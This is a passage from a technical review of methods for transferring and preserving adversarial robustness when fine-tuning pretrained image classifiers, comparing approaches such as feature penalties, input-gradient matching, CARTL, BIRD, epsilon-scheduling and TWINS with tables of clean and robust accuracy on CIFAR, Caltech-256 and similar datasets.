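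Training takes 20,000 steps. The first half updates only the head, as a warm start, and the second half updates everything except the batch-normalization parameters. To save time, Shafahi and colleagues computed $z_0$ once for each training image and stored it. This rules out data augmentation, because every cropped or flipped copy would need its own stored features. The original image's features are a poor substitute because they differed from the augmented copy's by a distance of about 5.5 on average.

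The table shows how λ affected a transfer from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, attacked with 20 steps of PGD.

| λ | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen backbone | 72.05 | 17.70 |
| 0.1 | 73.39 | 18.62 |
| 0.01 | 77.73 | 17.55 |
| 0.005 | 79.35 | 17.61 |
| 0.0025 | 81.90 | 15.42 |
| 0.001 | 86.15 | 4.70 |
| 0.0000001 | 89.07 | 0.61 |

At λ = 0.005, the model gains 7.3 points of clean accuracy over the frozen backbone and loses almost no robust accuracy. Lowering λ to 0.001 adds another 6.8 points of clean accuracy but lowers robust accuracy by 12.9 points. The penalty therefore preserves robustness up to about 80% clean accuracy, but not beyond that. Shafahi and colleagues compare the resulting clean accuracy with that of a frozen standard backbone, which scores 83.05%, and call the two comparable, but fine-tuning with almost no penalty reaches 89%.

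Chen and colleagues repeated the sweep with 100 steps of PGD and found nearly the same trade-off between clean and robust accuracy as Shafahi and colleagues, but at different values of λ. At λ = 0.005, they got lower robust accuracy (8.59%) and higher clean accuracy (84.86%) than Shafahi and colleagues did. At λ = 0.01, they got 81.45% clean and 16.67% robust accuracy, close to what Shafahi and colleagues got at 0.0025. Attacking held-out images is therefore a better way to choose λ than copying a published value.

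### Fitting the head first

The warm start is also a method in its own right: linear probing followed by full fine-tuning. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, explain why it should disturb the features less. In their simplified model, a linear backbone $B$ turns an image $x$ into features $Bx$, and a head $v$ predicts a number, $v\cdot Bx$. For squared error, the gradient with respect to the backbone is

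$$2\,(v\cdot Bx-y)\;v\,x^{\top}$$

The first factor is the prediction error. Suppose there is one feature, its value is 1, and the correct output is 2. A random head with weight 0.1 predicts 0.1, so training changes the feature to reduce an error that comes entirely from the head. A fitted head with weight 2 predicts correctly, so the gradient is zero and the feature does not change.

The last factor, $x^{\top}$, means that the backbone changes only in directions present in the training images. Images that differ in other directions partly keep their old features, while the head adjusts to the new features. Kumar and colleagues prove that this leaves some error on such images throughout training, so stopping early doesn't remove it. The guaranteed minimum error grows with the initial head's distance from the ideal one. If the pretrained features are perfect, starting from a fitted head avoids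 the error completely, but then fine-tuning has nothing to improve.

In a test on animal photographs, full fine-tuning moved a ResNet-50's features by 0.0188 on average, and fitting the head before fine-tuning the whole network cut this to 0.0011. Across ten test sets that differed from the training data, average accuracy was 68.9% with this two-step method, 66.2% with linear probing and 59.3% with full fine-tuning. These are clean accuracies from backbones without adversarial training, so they don't show that the method protects against attacks.

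Nern and colleagues' tests under attack gave mixed results, and the gradient above may explain why. Fitting the head removes the error caused by a bad head, but not the error caused by features that don't suit the new task. A classifier on a frozen CIFAR-100 backbone gets more than a quarter of CIFAR-10 images wrong, and that error can still drive large changes to the features during full fine-tuning. The last row of the λ table comes close to testing the warm start alone, because its penalty is negligible, and its robust accuracy was 0.61%.

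### Matching input gradients

The feature penalty compares the old and new backbones only on clean images. Suppose a feature equals 3 in both backbones on some photograph. An attack might move it to 3.1 in the old backbone and 8 in the new, but the penalty for that feature would still be zero.

A network can gain some robustness by learning to match a robust network's features on clean images, even if it starts with none. Vaishnavi, Eykholt and Rahmati (2022), in *Transferring Adversarial Robustness Through Robust Representation Matching*, trained a new ResNet-50 to reproduce the features of a robust AlexNet on clean images from a simplified version of ImageNet. This was about 18 times faster than adversarial training, but clean accuracy was about 6 points lower and robust accuracy about 12 points lower. Both networks were trained on the same task, so the experiment didn't test transfer to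 a new one.

A more direct approach is to match how the loss responds to small changes in the image. Write $J(x)=\nabla_x L$ for the input gradient, the slope of the loss with respect to each pixel value. For a small change δ,

$$L(x+\delta)\approx L(x)+\delta\cdot J(x)$$

A small enough attack should do about the same damage to two networks that have the same loss and the same input gradient on an image. Shao, Yi and colleagues (2021), in *How and When Adversarial Robustness Transfers in Knowledge Distillation?*, prove that a student network that matches its teacher perfectly on both is at least as robust as the teacher, provided both networks are linear throughout the attack budget. In practice, the match is not perfect and the networks are not exactly linear.

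Chan, Tay and Ong (2019), in *What it Thinks is Important is Important*, used this idea to transfer robustness to new tasks. They adversarially train a teacher on the source task, fit a new head for it on clean images from the new task, and freeze it. A student, which can have a different architecture, then trains on the same clean images with the loss

$$L+\lambda_{\text{adv}}L_{\text{adv}}+\lambda_{\text{diff}}\lVert J_{\text{student}}-J_{\text{teacher}}\rVert_2^2$$

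The middle term comes from a discriminator, a small network that learns to distinguish the student's input gradients from the teacher's, while the student learns to produce gradients that the discriminator can't tell apart from the teacher's. Although this term is called "adversarial", it uses no adversarial examples, so only the source training needs them.

The table gives accuracies on CIFAR-10. All the students have a robust Tiny-ImageNet teacher except the one marked MNIST, and they differ in how the method fits CIFAR images to the teacher's input size. (Tiny-ImageNet is a 200-class dataset of 64 × 64 images.)

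| Model | Clean | One-step attack | PGD, 5 steps | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen robust backbone, new head | 77.2 | 37.7 | 33.9 | 24.9 | 22.5 |
| Student, ordinary resizing | 88.7 | 54.0 | 52.5 | 45.1 | 43.0 |
| Student, random padding | 88.3 | 35.8 | 43.9 | 38.6 | 37.6 |
| Student, learned resizing | 93.2 | 65.0 | 58.8 | 32.4 | 18.7 |
| Student, MNIST teacher | 93.6 | 67.8 | 63.6 | 43.5 | – |
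| Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 | 87.25 | 56.2 | 55.5 | 45.9 | 45.3 |

The best student's accuracy under 100 steps of PGD is within 2.3 points of that from adversarial training, and its clean accuracy is slightly higher. Training the student takes 347 seconds per epoch, compared with 815 for adversarial training.

Other rows give reason to doubt these figures. The student with learned resizing falls from 58.8% to 18.7% as the number of attack steps grows. With random padding, a single-step attack does more damage than 100-step PGD, so PGD is missing harmful changes. The MNIST teacher, with its new head, scored only 33.4% on clean CIFAR-10 images and 0.12% under attack, so it had almost no robustness to transfer. Its student's 43.5% is probably due in large part to a curved loss surface that makes the attack less effective. Chan and colleagues published before AutoAttack existed, and the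 strongest attack in their tables is 100-step PGD.

The argument about slopes doesn't explain most of the gain either. In a transfer from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, the squared difference between gradients alone gave 3.9% robust accuracy, the discriminator alone gave 16.0%, and both together gave 21.7%. Adding the discriminator also lowered clean accuracy from 78.4% to 62.4%.

Shao and colleagues provide better evidence that gradient matching produces real robustness. They matched gradients without a discriminator on ImageNet, using a robust ResNet-50 as one of their teachers. This raised a student's robust accuracy to 37.5%, from 1.5% with ordinary distillation, in which a student copies only its teacher's predictions. They saw a similar trend with AutoAttack. But their teachers and students all classified ImageNet, so this doesn't establish that the robustness would carry over to a new task.

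### Limiting how layers amplify an attack

Cooperative adversarially robust transfer learning (CARTL), a method from Chen and colleagues, freezes the early blocks of a network and retrains the last $k$. It has one part for each stage of training.

The first part, feature distance minimization, adds a term to the usual adversarial loss during source training. This term penalizes the distance between the frozen part's features for a clean image and for its attacked version. This addresses the gap in Learning without Forgetting, but it requires adversarial examples during source training, and whoever trains the source model must choose $k$ in advance.

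The second part, non-expansive fine-tuning, uses only clean images from the new task. Any remaining difference between clean and attacked features can grow as it passes through the retrained layers. If six layers each stretch a difference by up to 1.5 times, the total can reach 1.5⁶, or about 11 times. Chen and colleagues therefore rescale each retrained layer's weights:

$$W_*=\beta\,\frac{W}{\sigma(W)}$$

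Here $\sigma(W)$ is the largest factor by which $W$ can stretch any input, so the rescaled layer can stretch the difference between two inputs by a factor of at most β, which is 1 or less. Batch normalization then rescales the signals and can undo some of the shrinking, so this bound isn't guaranteed for the whole network.

The table shows the two parts separately for a transfer from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under 100 steps of PGD.

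| Method | 4 blocks retrained | 6 blocks | 8 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retraining | 83.22 / 25.23 | 86.92 / 25.38 | 90.82 / 18.54 |
| Non-expansive fine-tuning only | 83.72 / 26.29 | 86.87 / 27.95 | 90.92 / 29.97 |
| Both parts | 85.51 / 28.47 | 87.79 / 30.94 | 91.30 / 29.34 |

Non-expansive fine-tuning helps most when many blocks are retrained, adding 11.4 points of robust accuracy at eight blocks. Feature distance minimization adds two to three points at four and six blocks and nothing at eight. Non-expansive fine-tuning, the more useful of the two, doesn't require control over the source training, so it can be used on a downloaded robust model.

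The main claim for CARTL is that it improves robust accuracy by about 28 points over Learning without Forgetting at about 90% clean accuracy, where Learning without Forgetting has almost no robustness left. Ordinary retraining is a harder baseline, since retraining eight blocks gives higher clean and robust accuracy than every setting of Learning without Forgetting that Chen and colleagues tried. The pattern held on other datasets. In transfer from CIFAR-100 to German traffic signs, robust accuracy was 15.85% with Learning without Forgetting, 30.25% with ordinary retraining and 47.34% with CARTL.

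Ordinary retraining does well partly because of how Chen and colleagues handled batch normalization, whose running averages normally keep updating even in frozen blocks. In a transfer from CIFAR-10 to house numbers, freezing the learned scales and shifts in the retrained layers raised robust accuracy from 3.88% to 4.90%. Also freezing the running averages in the early layers raised it to 11.52%, while clean accuracy fell by less than half a point overall. On traffic signs, however, freezing those averages lowered clean accuracy by more than three points.

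### Matching the structure of the features

Pogoncheff and Beyeler (2025), in *BIRD*, match relationships between images instead of the features themselves. BIRD stands for Behavior Induction via Representation-structure Distillation. It starts with a student trained normally on the new task and a robust teacher trained on another dataset. After choosing one layer in each, it fine-tunes the student on clean images with the loss

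$$\alpha L+(1-\alpha)(1-\mathrm{CKA}),\qquad \mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}M_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}M_{ij}^2}}$$

$K_{ij}$ measures how similar the teacher's features are for images $i$ and $j$, and $M_{ij}$ measures the same for the student's features. If two images are close together in the teacher's feature space and a third is far away, the same should be true in the student's, though the individual feature values can be completely different. The two networks can therefore have different architectures, layer sizes and classes.

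These experiments measure robustness to corruptions such as blur and noise, not to adversarial attacks. The teachers were trained on 15 kinds of corruption, and the tests used four others. The table shows a ResNet-18's average accuracy over clean and corrupted images. "Hints" is an older method that matches feature values through a linear map.

| Method | CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 to Tiny-ImageNet |
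|---|---|---|
| Student before transfer | 52.03 | 20.56 |
| Linear probing | 16.93 | 20.95 |
| Full fine-tuning | 51.95 | 20.75 |
| Linear probing, then full fine-tuning | 50.63 | 23.66 |
| Hints | 52.20 | 20.71 |
| Learning without Forgetting | 55.42 | 24.48 |
| BIRD | 57.39 | 24.49 |

BIRD came first in all nine combinations of network and datasets, but it led the next-best method by at most 2.8 points, and by 0.01 points on ResNet-18 from CIFAR-100 to Tiny-ImageNet. Clean accuracy fell by 2 to 4 points. The method also worked with a student 25 times larger than its teacher.

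These gains may not carry over to attacks. Blur and noise aren't tailored to the network, whereas an attacker searches for the changes that most disrupt it. A student could copy all the teacher's similarities on clean images and still be vulnerable to such changes. Pogoncheff and Beyeler didn't test for this vulnerability.

### Protecting backbones that were never robust

Most of these methods need a robust source model, but few of the largest pretrained models are robust. *Proxy Robustness in Vision Language Models is Effortlessly Transferable* (2026) points out that traditional robust distillation has the same limitation, which makes it hard to use with vision-language models.

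Two newer defences start from an ordinary pretrained model. Liu and colleagues leave the model unchanged and pass each image through a separate network, a robust auto-encoder, before the model receives it. Training the auto-encoder requires no access to the model. But the theory behind it relies on a loss that compares clean and attacked images, so the method mainly avoids the computation needed to adversarially train the large model. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) aims to tune a public backbone adversarially once and reuse it for many tasks. It assumes that attackers compute their images on the public backbone, not on the finished classifier. Such attacks are easier to resist than the PGD attacks above, which use the finished classifier's gradients.

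### Cost, access and strength of testing

| Method | Use of adversarial examples | Access to the source model | Extra work on the new task | Strongest attack in the tests above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning without Forgetting | Source training | Weights | One pass to store features | PGD, 100 steps |
| Linear probing, then full fine-tuning | Source training | Weights | Very little | PGD, 20 steps |
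| Input-gradient matching (Chan and colleagues) | Source training | Weights, for computing gradients | Teacher and student gradients, discriminator | PGD, 100 steps |
| CARTL, both parts | Source training, with an added penalty | Control of source training | Rescaling of weights | PGD, 100 steps |
| Non-expansive fine-tuning only | Source training | Weights | Rescaling of weights | PGD, 100 steps |
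| BIRD | None (corrupted images instead) | Features from one layer | A teacher pass for each batch | None |

For someone who has downloaded a robust model, non-expansive fine-tuning with frozen early blocks looks like the best first choice. It takes little compute and was tested against a reasonably strong attack, though AutoAttack might lower the reported robustness. The evidence comes from small images and source models trained on CIFAR or traffic signs, so its performance with a robust ImageNet backbone is uncertain.

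Robustness kept this way is still well below what adversarial training on the new task achieves. At about 87% to 88% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, CARTL reached 30.94% under 100 steps of PGD, while the adversarially trained network of Chan and colleagues reached 45.3% with a similar architecture. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) also concludes that high robustness still requires adversarial fine-tuning.

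## Does a robust starting point help adversarial training on the new task?

Adversarial training on the new task usually reaches higher robust accuracy from a robust starting point than from random weights or a standard model. The advantage is largest when only a small part of the network is trained, and it can shrink to about one point when the whole network is trained on a large dataset. Gradually raising the perturbation budget helps a standard model nearly catch up in clean accuracy, but not in robust accuracy. Unless labelled otherwise, accuracies below are robust accuracies after this training.

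### Pretraining on a shrunken ImageNet

Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019), in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, responded to a 2018 finding that ImageNet pretraining often doesn't improve accuracy over training for long enough from random weights. They suspected that it would still improve robustness. They adversarially trained a Wide-ResNet on ImageNet shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels, the size of CIFAR images, then adversarially fine-tuned the whole network on CIFAR for five epochs. The baseline was adversarially trained on CIFAR from random weights. The table gives accuracy in percent, with robust accuracy measured under 20-step PGD at ℓ∞ 8/255.

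| Training | CIFAR-10: clean | CIFAR-10: robust | CIFAR-100: clean | CIFAR-100: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, from random weights | 96.0 | 0.0 | 81.0 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial, from random weights | 87.3 | 45.8 | 59.1 | 24.3 |
| Adversarial pretraining, then adversarial fine-tuning | 87.1 | 57.4 | 59.2 | 33.5 |

Pretraining adds 11.6 points of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 9.2 on CIFAR-100, while clean accuracy barely changes. On CIFAR-10, the share of correct answers that remain correct under attack rises from 52% to 66%.

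The overlap between ImageNet and CIFAR explains little of this. When Hendrycks and colleagues removed 153 ImageNet classes related to CIFAR-10 and repeated the experiment with a smaller network, robust accuracy fell by only 1.04 points. The type of pretraining mattered more. Pretraining gave substantial robustness only when it was done against an attacker who could cause any error, and not when it used clean images or an attacker who aims for one particular wrong class.

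Adversarially training only the last layer of the pretrained network gave 46.6% on CIFAR-10 and 26.1% on CIFAR-100. Both figures are slightly higher than those from adversarially training a whole network from random weights.

The 11.6-point gain may be partly due to a weak baseline. The CIFAR-10 network trained from random weights reached 100% accuracy on attacked training images but only 45.8% on attacked test images, so it had overfitted badly. Fine-tuning for five epochs leaves much less time to overfit. Later researchers, including Hua and colleagues, stop adversarial training when validation performance peaks, and doing the same for the baseline might have narrowed the gap.

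### When labelled images are scarce

Hendrycks and colleagues cite earlier theory suggesting that robust classifiers need far more training data than ordinary ones. If pretraining replaces some of that data, it should help most on small datasets.

In Shafahi and colleagues' low-data experiment on CIFAR-100, with an ℓ∞ bound of 5/255, adversarial training from random weights gave lower clean and robust accuracy than adversarial fine-tuning of a robust ImageNet ResNet-50. With very few images per class, freezing the same backbone and training a new head on clean images did better than both. With more images, adversarial fine-tuning gave the highest robust accuracy, but the frozen backbone still had the highest clean accuracy. Results on subsets of CIFAR-10 were similar overall.

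With all 500 images per class, the frozen backbone has only about half the robust accuracy of a network adversarially trained from random weights. The frozen backbone is therefore the most robust choice only when labelled images are very scarce, though it takes the least compute to train.

Shafahi and colleagues don't make clear whether their adversarial fine-tuning updated the whole network or only the last layer. If it updated only the last layer, full adversarial fine-tuning might overtake the frozen backbone at a different number of images.

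### Standard and robust starts compared

Most people choosing a backbone will choose between a standard and a robust pretrained model, since few would start from random weights. Hua and colleagues adversarially fine-tuned both kinds in six ways, with an ℓ∞ perturbation limit of 8/255. The table gives accuracy (%) under ten-step PGD with the same limit, listing the standard start first.

| Parts updated | Swin, Caltech-256 | ViT, Caltech-256 | Swin, CIFAR-10 | ViT, CIFAR-10 |
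|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 34.77 / 49.13 | 25.91 / 36.68 | 51.79 / 59.12 | 50.45 / 51.62 |
| Head and adapters | 10.27 / 52.73 | 10.94 / 46.51 | 32.83 / 55.70 | 29.13 / 52.63 |
| Head and LoRA | 0.28 / 50.25 | 1.07 / 45.16 | 47.67 / 56.88 | 47.68 / 56.28 |
| Head and bias terms | 1.44 / 52.43 | 16.07 / 47.19 | 35.02 / 56.94 | 31.19 / 52.94 |
| Head and visual prompts | 18.36 / 53.07 | 9.89 / 46.79 | 35.12 / 57.38 | 31.40 / 54.25 |
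| Head only (linear probing) | 0.60 / 54.47 | 0.50 / 48.22 | 1.62 / 37.30 | 0.21 / 35.81 |

Starting from a robust backbone gives better results in all 24 comparisons. With a standard backbone, linear probing never reaches 2%, and no method that leaves most of the backbone frozen reaches 20% on Caltech-256. Hua and colleagues also tried CLIP, a model pretrained on a much larger collection of images and captions, but it still did worse than the robust backbone.

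The starting point matters much less when the whole network trains. With ViT on CIFAR-10, the robust start adds only 1.2 points. CIFAR-10 has about 35,000 more training images than Caltech-256 in this split, so the network has more opportunity to learn robust features during fine-tuning.

Swin's larger gains may also come partly from extra pretraining data. Hua and colleagues describe their robust Swin as pretrained on the usual 1,000-class ImageNet, but *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* lists the robust Swin from the same public collection as trained first on the much larger ImageNet-22k. This explanation applies only if Hua and colleagues used that version.

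### Why small updates rarely create robustness

Linear probing can't repair a fragile backbone. Suppose $x$ is a picture of a cat, $x'$ is a picture of a dog, and an attacker can find a change δ within the budget that gives the cat picture the dog's features:

$$h(x+\delta)=h(x')$$

If the frozen backbone $h$ gives two images from different classes the same features, any head must give both the same answer and so get at least one wrong. Training the head on attacked images doesn't help because it doesn't change $h$. Standard backbones can come close to this situation. Engstrom and colleagues could often match one image's features to another's while the first image still looked like itself.

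Other small updates change the backbone only in limited ways. New biases, for example, can change which neurons are active but not how strongly the layer itself amplifies an attack. A layer computes $Wx+b$, so a change $\delta$ in its input changes its output by $W\delta$, whatever the bias $b$ is.

LoRA changes $W$ only by adding a low-rank matrix. Hua and colleagues used rank 16 on the query and value matrices of each attention block. In ViT-B these matrices are 768 × 768, so each updated matrix gives the same output as before along at least 752 independent input directions.

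These limits make robustness harder to learn, but they don't rule it out. On CIFAR-10, LoRA reaches nearly 48% robust accuracy from both standard backbones, within about four points of full fine-tuning. On Caltech-256, its clean accuracy is only 0.29% with Swin and 1.01% with ViT, while guessing among the 257 classes would give about 0.4%. The Caltech-256 networks have learned almost nothing about the task, so at least some of the poor results from standard models are failures of training, which a better procedure might fix.

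### Raising the budget gradually

*Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* found that, in full fine-tuning, adversarial training at a fixed budget delays learning of the new task. On clean images, validation accuracy started to rise in the first epoch. At ℓ∞ 4/255, it took until about epoch 10 of 50 to pass 5% on Caltech-256, until epoch 25 on Cars, and until after epoch 30 on Aircraft. Longer delays went with lower final accuracy, with an absolute correlation above 0.9. Some of that correlation follows from how the two are measured, because a run that never learns has both a long delay and low final accuracy.

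One possible reason learning stalls is that, until the network has some robust features, guessing can give a lower loss under attack than learning the task. On a task with 100 classes, a model that gives every class equal probability has a cross-entropy loss of ln 100, or about 4.6, with or without an attack. If another model gives the correct class a probability of 90% on a clean image, but an attack reduces this to 0.1%, its loss under attack is ln 1000, or about 6.9.

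The proposed remedy, epsilon-scheduling, starts with clean images and raises the budget later. If the target budget is $\varepsilon_g$, the budget at epoch $t$ is

$$\varepsilon(t)=\begin{cases}0 & t<T_1\\[2pt] \dfrac{t-T_1}{T_2-T_1}\,\varepsilon_g & T_1\le t<T_2\\[6pt] \varepsilon_g & t\ge T_2\end{cases}$$

The experiments used $T_1=12$ and $T_2=37$ in a run of 50 epochs. With a target of 4/255, the budget is zero until epoch 12, reaches 1.6/255 at epoch 22, and stays at 4/255 from epoch 37 onwards.

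The next table averages results over four standard backbones pretrained on labelled images: ViT, Swin, ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy at 4/255 under a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size.

| Dataset | Fixed budget | Rising budget |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 7.5 / 3.8 | 66.0 / 23.6 |
| Cars | 36.7 / 20.2 | 79.3 / 34.8 |
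| CUB-200 (birds) | 60.2 / 30.9 | 77.7 / 32.5 |
| Stanford Dogs | 61.1 / 24.6 | 72.7 / 20.6 |
| Caltech-256 | 74.7 / 50.1 | 82.5 / 48.6 |

The schedule raises clean accuracy on every dataset. Robust accuracy rises a lot on Aircraft and Cars, where some or all of the fixed-budget runs had failed, but changes little on CUB-200 and falls slightly on Dogs and Caltech-256. The schedule therefore mainly fixes failed training runs and doesn't reliably add robustness to runs that already worked.

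The improvement looks more uniform in expected robustness, the paper's average over all budgets up to the target. The schedule raised this average in all 30 combinations of backbone and dataset, including those with two CLIP backbones, at both 4/255 and 8/255. But in 9 of the 30 combinations at 4/255, accuracy against the full 4/255 attack fell. The average can still rise in such cases because the paper estimates it from tests at steps of 1/255, which gives the full attack only one-eighth of the weight.

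Raising the perturbation budget gradually is essential. A standard Swin trained on clean images of cars until epoch 12, and then at the full 4/255 budget, ended with a clean accuracy of 1.9%. Raising the budget between epochs 5 and 25 gave the highest robust accuracy of the schedules tested, 48.6%, compared with 43.2% for the default schedule. AutoAttack lowered the default schedule's scores by about one point or less on Cars and Aircraft, so weak attacks don't explain the gains.

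### Does a schedule replace robust pretraining?

The paper also tested robust versions of the same four architectures, so they can be compared directly with the standard ones. The table shows results on Aircraft, the dataset where fixed-budget training from a standard start did worst. Each cell again gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy at 4/255.

| Backbone | Standard start, rising budget | Robust start, rising budget | Robust start, fixed budget |
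|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 58.6 / 13.2 | 63.5 / 34.8 | 63.0 / 43.3 |
| Swin | 73.8 / 32.0 | 77.2 / 49.9 | 74.0 / 56.5 |
| ConvNeXt | 78.4 / 38.0 | 80.2 / 49.7 | 78.3 / 62.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 53.1 / 11.1 | 66.5 / 36.2 | 63.1 / 41.8 |

When both starts use the same schedule, the robust start leads by 12 to 25 points of robust accuracy. Robust backbones do better on this dataset with a fixed budget, and the robust start trained that way leads the scheduled standard start by 24 to 31 points. ConvNeXt is a particularly demanding test because its standard version had also trained on ImageNet-22k, while its robust version had trained only on the 1,000-class ImageNet.

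The gap is smaller on easier tasks. On Caltech-256, the standard ConvNeXt with a schedule reaches 61.45%, and the robust one at a fixed budget reaches 67.11%. The standard version has 4.2 points more clean accuracy, so it could be the better choice if attacks are rare.

### Is the benefit just higher clean accuracy?

In *A Study of the Effects of Transfer Learning on Adversarial Robustness*, Vaishnavi, Eykholt and Rahmati (2024) offer another reason to doubt that robustness itself carries over. They tested supervised and self-supervised pretraining on 12 new tasks with different amounts of data. They measured both accuracy under attack and certified robustness, which requires a proof that no change within the budget can alter the model's answer. They concluded that transfer learning improves robustness by raising clean accuracy, not by passing on robustness from the source task.

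A model that classifies more clean images correctly can score higher under attack even if the same share of its correct answers survives. This accounts for much of the gain in Hua and colleagues' results for full fine-tuning on Caltech-256. With ViT, the robust start raises clean accuracy from 52.82% to 71.01%, while the share of correct answers that survive attack rises only from 49% to 52%. Higher clean accuracy alone would explain 8.9 of the 10.8 points gained in accuracy under attack. With Swin, it would explain 8.1 of 14.4 points.

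But higher clean accuracy can't explain every gain in robustness. Hendrycks and colleagues gained 11.6 points of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with no gain in clean accuracy. On Aircraft, the standard ConvNeXt with a schedule and the robust one with a fixed budget have almost identical clean accuracy, 78.4% and 78.3%, but their robust accuracies differ by 24 points. Some of that difference comes from the schedule, but when both models use the schedule, the robust ConvNeXt still leads by nearly 12 points, with only 1.8 points more clean accuracy. Vaishnavi and colleagues' conclusion therefore seems too strong as a general rule, though it is a good reason to report clean accuracy beside every claimed gain in robustness.

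### Cost and reuse

A robust backbone is expensive to train but can be reused for many tasks. Kumano suggests that a large developer could pay for adversarial pretraining once and recover the cost by licensing the model.

The experiment of Hendrycks and colleagues gives a rough idea of how many tasks would have to reuse a pretrained backbone to save computation overall. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, roughly 26 times as many as CIFAR-10. If pretraining also takes 100 epochs with the same attack, it uses as much computation as 26 adversarial training runs on CIFAR-10 from random weights. Fine-tuning for 5 epochs instead of training for 100 saves 95% of one such run, so the total savings would match the computation used for pretraining after about 27 tasks of that size. Smaller tasks save less computation each, so it would take more of them.

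Starting from a robust backbone instead of a standard one gives higher robust accuracy for the same computation, or similar accuracy from a shorter run or from training fewer parameters. It doesn't reduce the computation per training step, because adversarial fine-tuning still has to attack every batch. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* estimates that with a ten-step attack, adversarial fine-tuning takes ten times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning.

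The *Guide* found that the benefit of a robust starting point depends on the compute available for fine-tuning. Robust pretraining clearly worked best when the whole network trained for only 5 epochs or when only the head trained. When the whole network trained for 50 epochs, ordinary supervised pretraining gave the best results across clean images, common corruptions and three attack norms. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of robust pretraining, because all five robust backbones were pretrained on the 1,000-class ImageNet, while some of the supervised ones were pretrained on ImageNet-22k.

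A team may have to start from a standard backbone, because nearly all widely used public backbones are standard models and a robust version of the preferred architecture may not exist. Pretraining a robust one from scratch would rarely be worth the compute for one small task. Starting from a standard backbone and gradually raising the perturbation budget during training is a reasonable fallback, especially when training at a fixed budget fails.

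## How should a robust backbone be fine-tuned adversarially?

A good default is to train a new head on attacked images with the robust backbone frozen, then adversarially fine-tune more of the network at a low learning rate, starting from that head. More elaborate methods usually add about one point of robust accuracy, and the largest published gain comes mostly from a dataset that overlaps with ImageNet. Making the training attacks with one gradient step instead of seven cuts training time to about a quarter and lowers robust accuracy by 0.4 to 1.9 points on average. Robust accuracies below are at ℓ∞ 8/255 unless stated otherwise.

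### TWINS and the pretraining statistics

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *TWINS*, first tried two existing ways of protecting a robust ResNet-50 during adversarial fine-tuning. One applied the feature penalty from Learning without Forgetting to attacked images, and the other kept training the network on attacked ImageNet images alongside the new task. On CIFAR-10, neither method improved clean or robust accuracy. On Caltech-256, both raised clean accuracy slightly but lowered robust accuracy. They suspected that both methods keep the network too close to its old task.

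Their alternative preserves only the statistics in the batch-normalization layers. Such a layer subtracts a mean from each signal and divides by a standard deviation. During training, it computes both from the current batch and stores running averages of them for later use. After robust pretraining, those averages describe how the network responds to attacked ImageNet images.

TWINS trains two networks that share their weights. The Adaptive Net normalizes with the current batch's statistics, and the Frozen Net with the stored ones from pretraining. In each step, the trainer attacks the Adaptive Net to alter a batch of $B$ images, sends half of them through each network, and updates the shared weights to reduce

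$$\sum_{i=1}^{B/2} L\big(f_{\text{adaptive}}(\tilde x_i),\,y_i\big)\;+\;\lambda\sum_{i=B/2+1}^{B} L\big(f_{\text{frozen}}(\tilde x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

where $\tilde x_i$ is an attacked image. The finished classifier uses only the Adaptive Net. Because each image passes through just one of the networks, TWINS takes hardly more time or memory than ordinary adversarial training.

Liu and colleagues also argue that the Frozen Net improves the gradients. Suppose a filter has weights $w$. In an ordinary batch-normalization layer, doubling $w$ doubles both the signal and its standard deviation, so the output stays the same. The loss then depends only on the direction $u=w/\lVert w\rVert$, and

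$$\lVert\nabla_w L\rVert=\frac{1}{\lVert w\rVert}\,\lVert\nabla_u L\rVert$$

Halving the weights doubles the gradient without changing the network's outputs. Weight decay steadily shrinks the weights, so it can enlarge both the gradients and their noise. In the Frozen Net, the standard deviation is constant, so a larger gradient must come from a steeper loss.

Liu and colleagues found that TWINS produced larger gradients than ordinary adversarial training, with less relative variation in most epochs. The weights also moved away from their starting point faster. The formula explains only some of this. As they acknowledge, shrinking the weights multiplies the average gradient and its noise by the same factor, so the relative variation should not change.

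To test whether the stored statistics matter, they replaced them with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which carry no information about ImageNet. Clean and robust accuracy both fell, but this version still beat ordinary adversarial training in clean or robust accuracy on some datasets, including CIFAR-100 and Stanford Dogs. Some of the benefit must therefore come from having a second, fixed normalization rather than from the pretrained statistics.

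TWINS raised clean accuracy by 2.18 points and accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.21 points on average across five datasets, though robust accuracy fell slightly on Caltech-256 and CUB-200. The gains were smaller, 1.46 and 0.69 points, when the baseline was TRADES. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that also rewards similar predictions for the clean and attacked versions of an image.

The robust gain from TWINS looks even smaller given how much it varies with the backbone and with when training stops. The largest contribution, 3.26 points on CIFAR-100, comes with a backbone pretrained at 4/255, while backbones pretrained at 1/255, 2/255 and 8/255 give gains of only 0.8 to 1.2 points on the same dataset. TWINS also helps partly by reducing overfitting late in training, which early stopping can do too. Under ten-step PGD, its average lead is 1.8 points at the last epoch but 0.6 when each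 method uses the checkpoint from its best epoch.

TWINS also needs batch normalization. Swin and ViT use layer normalization, which computes its statistics separately for each image and stores none to freeze.

### AutoLoRa and the clean objective

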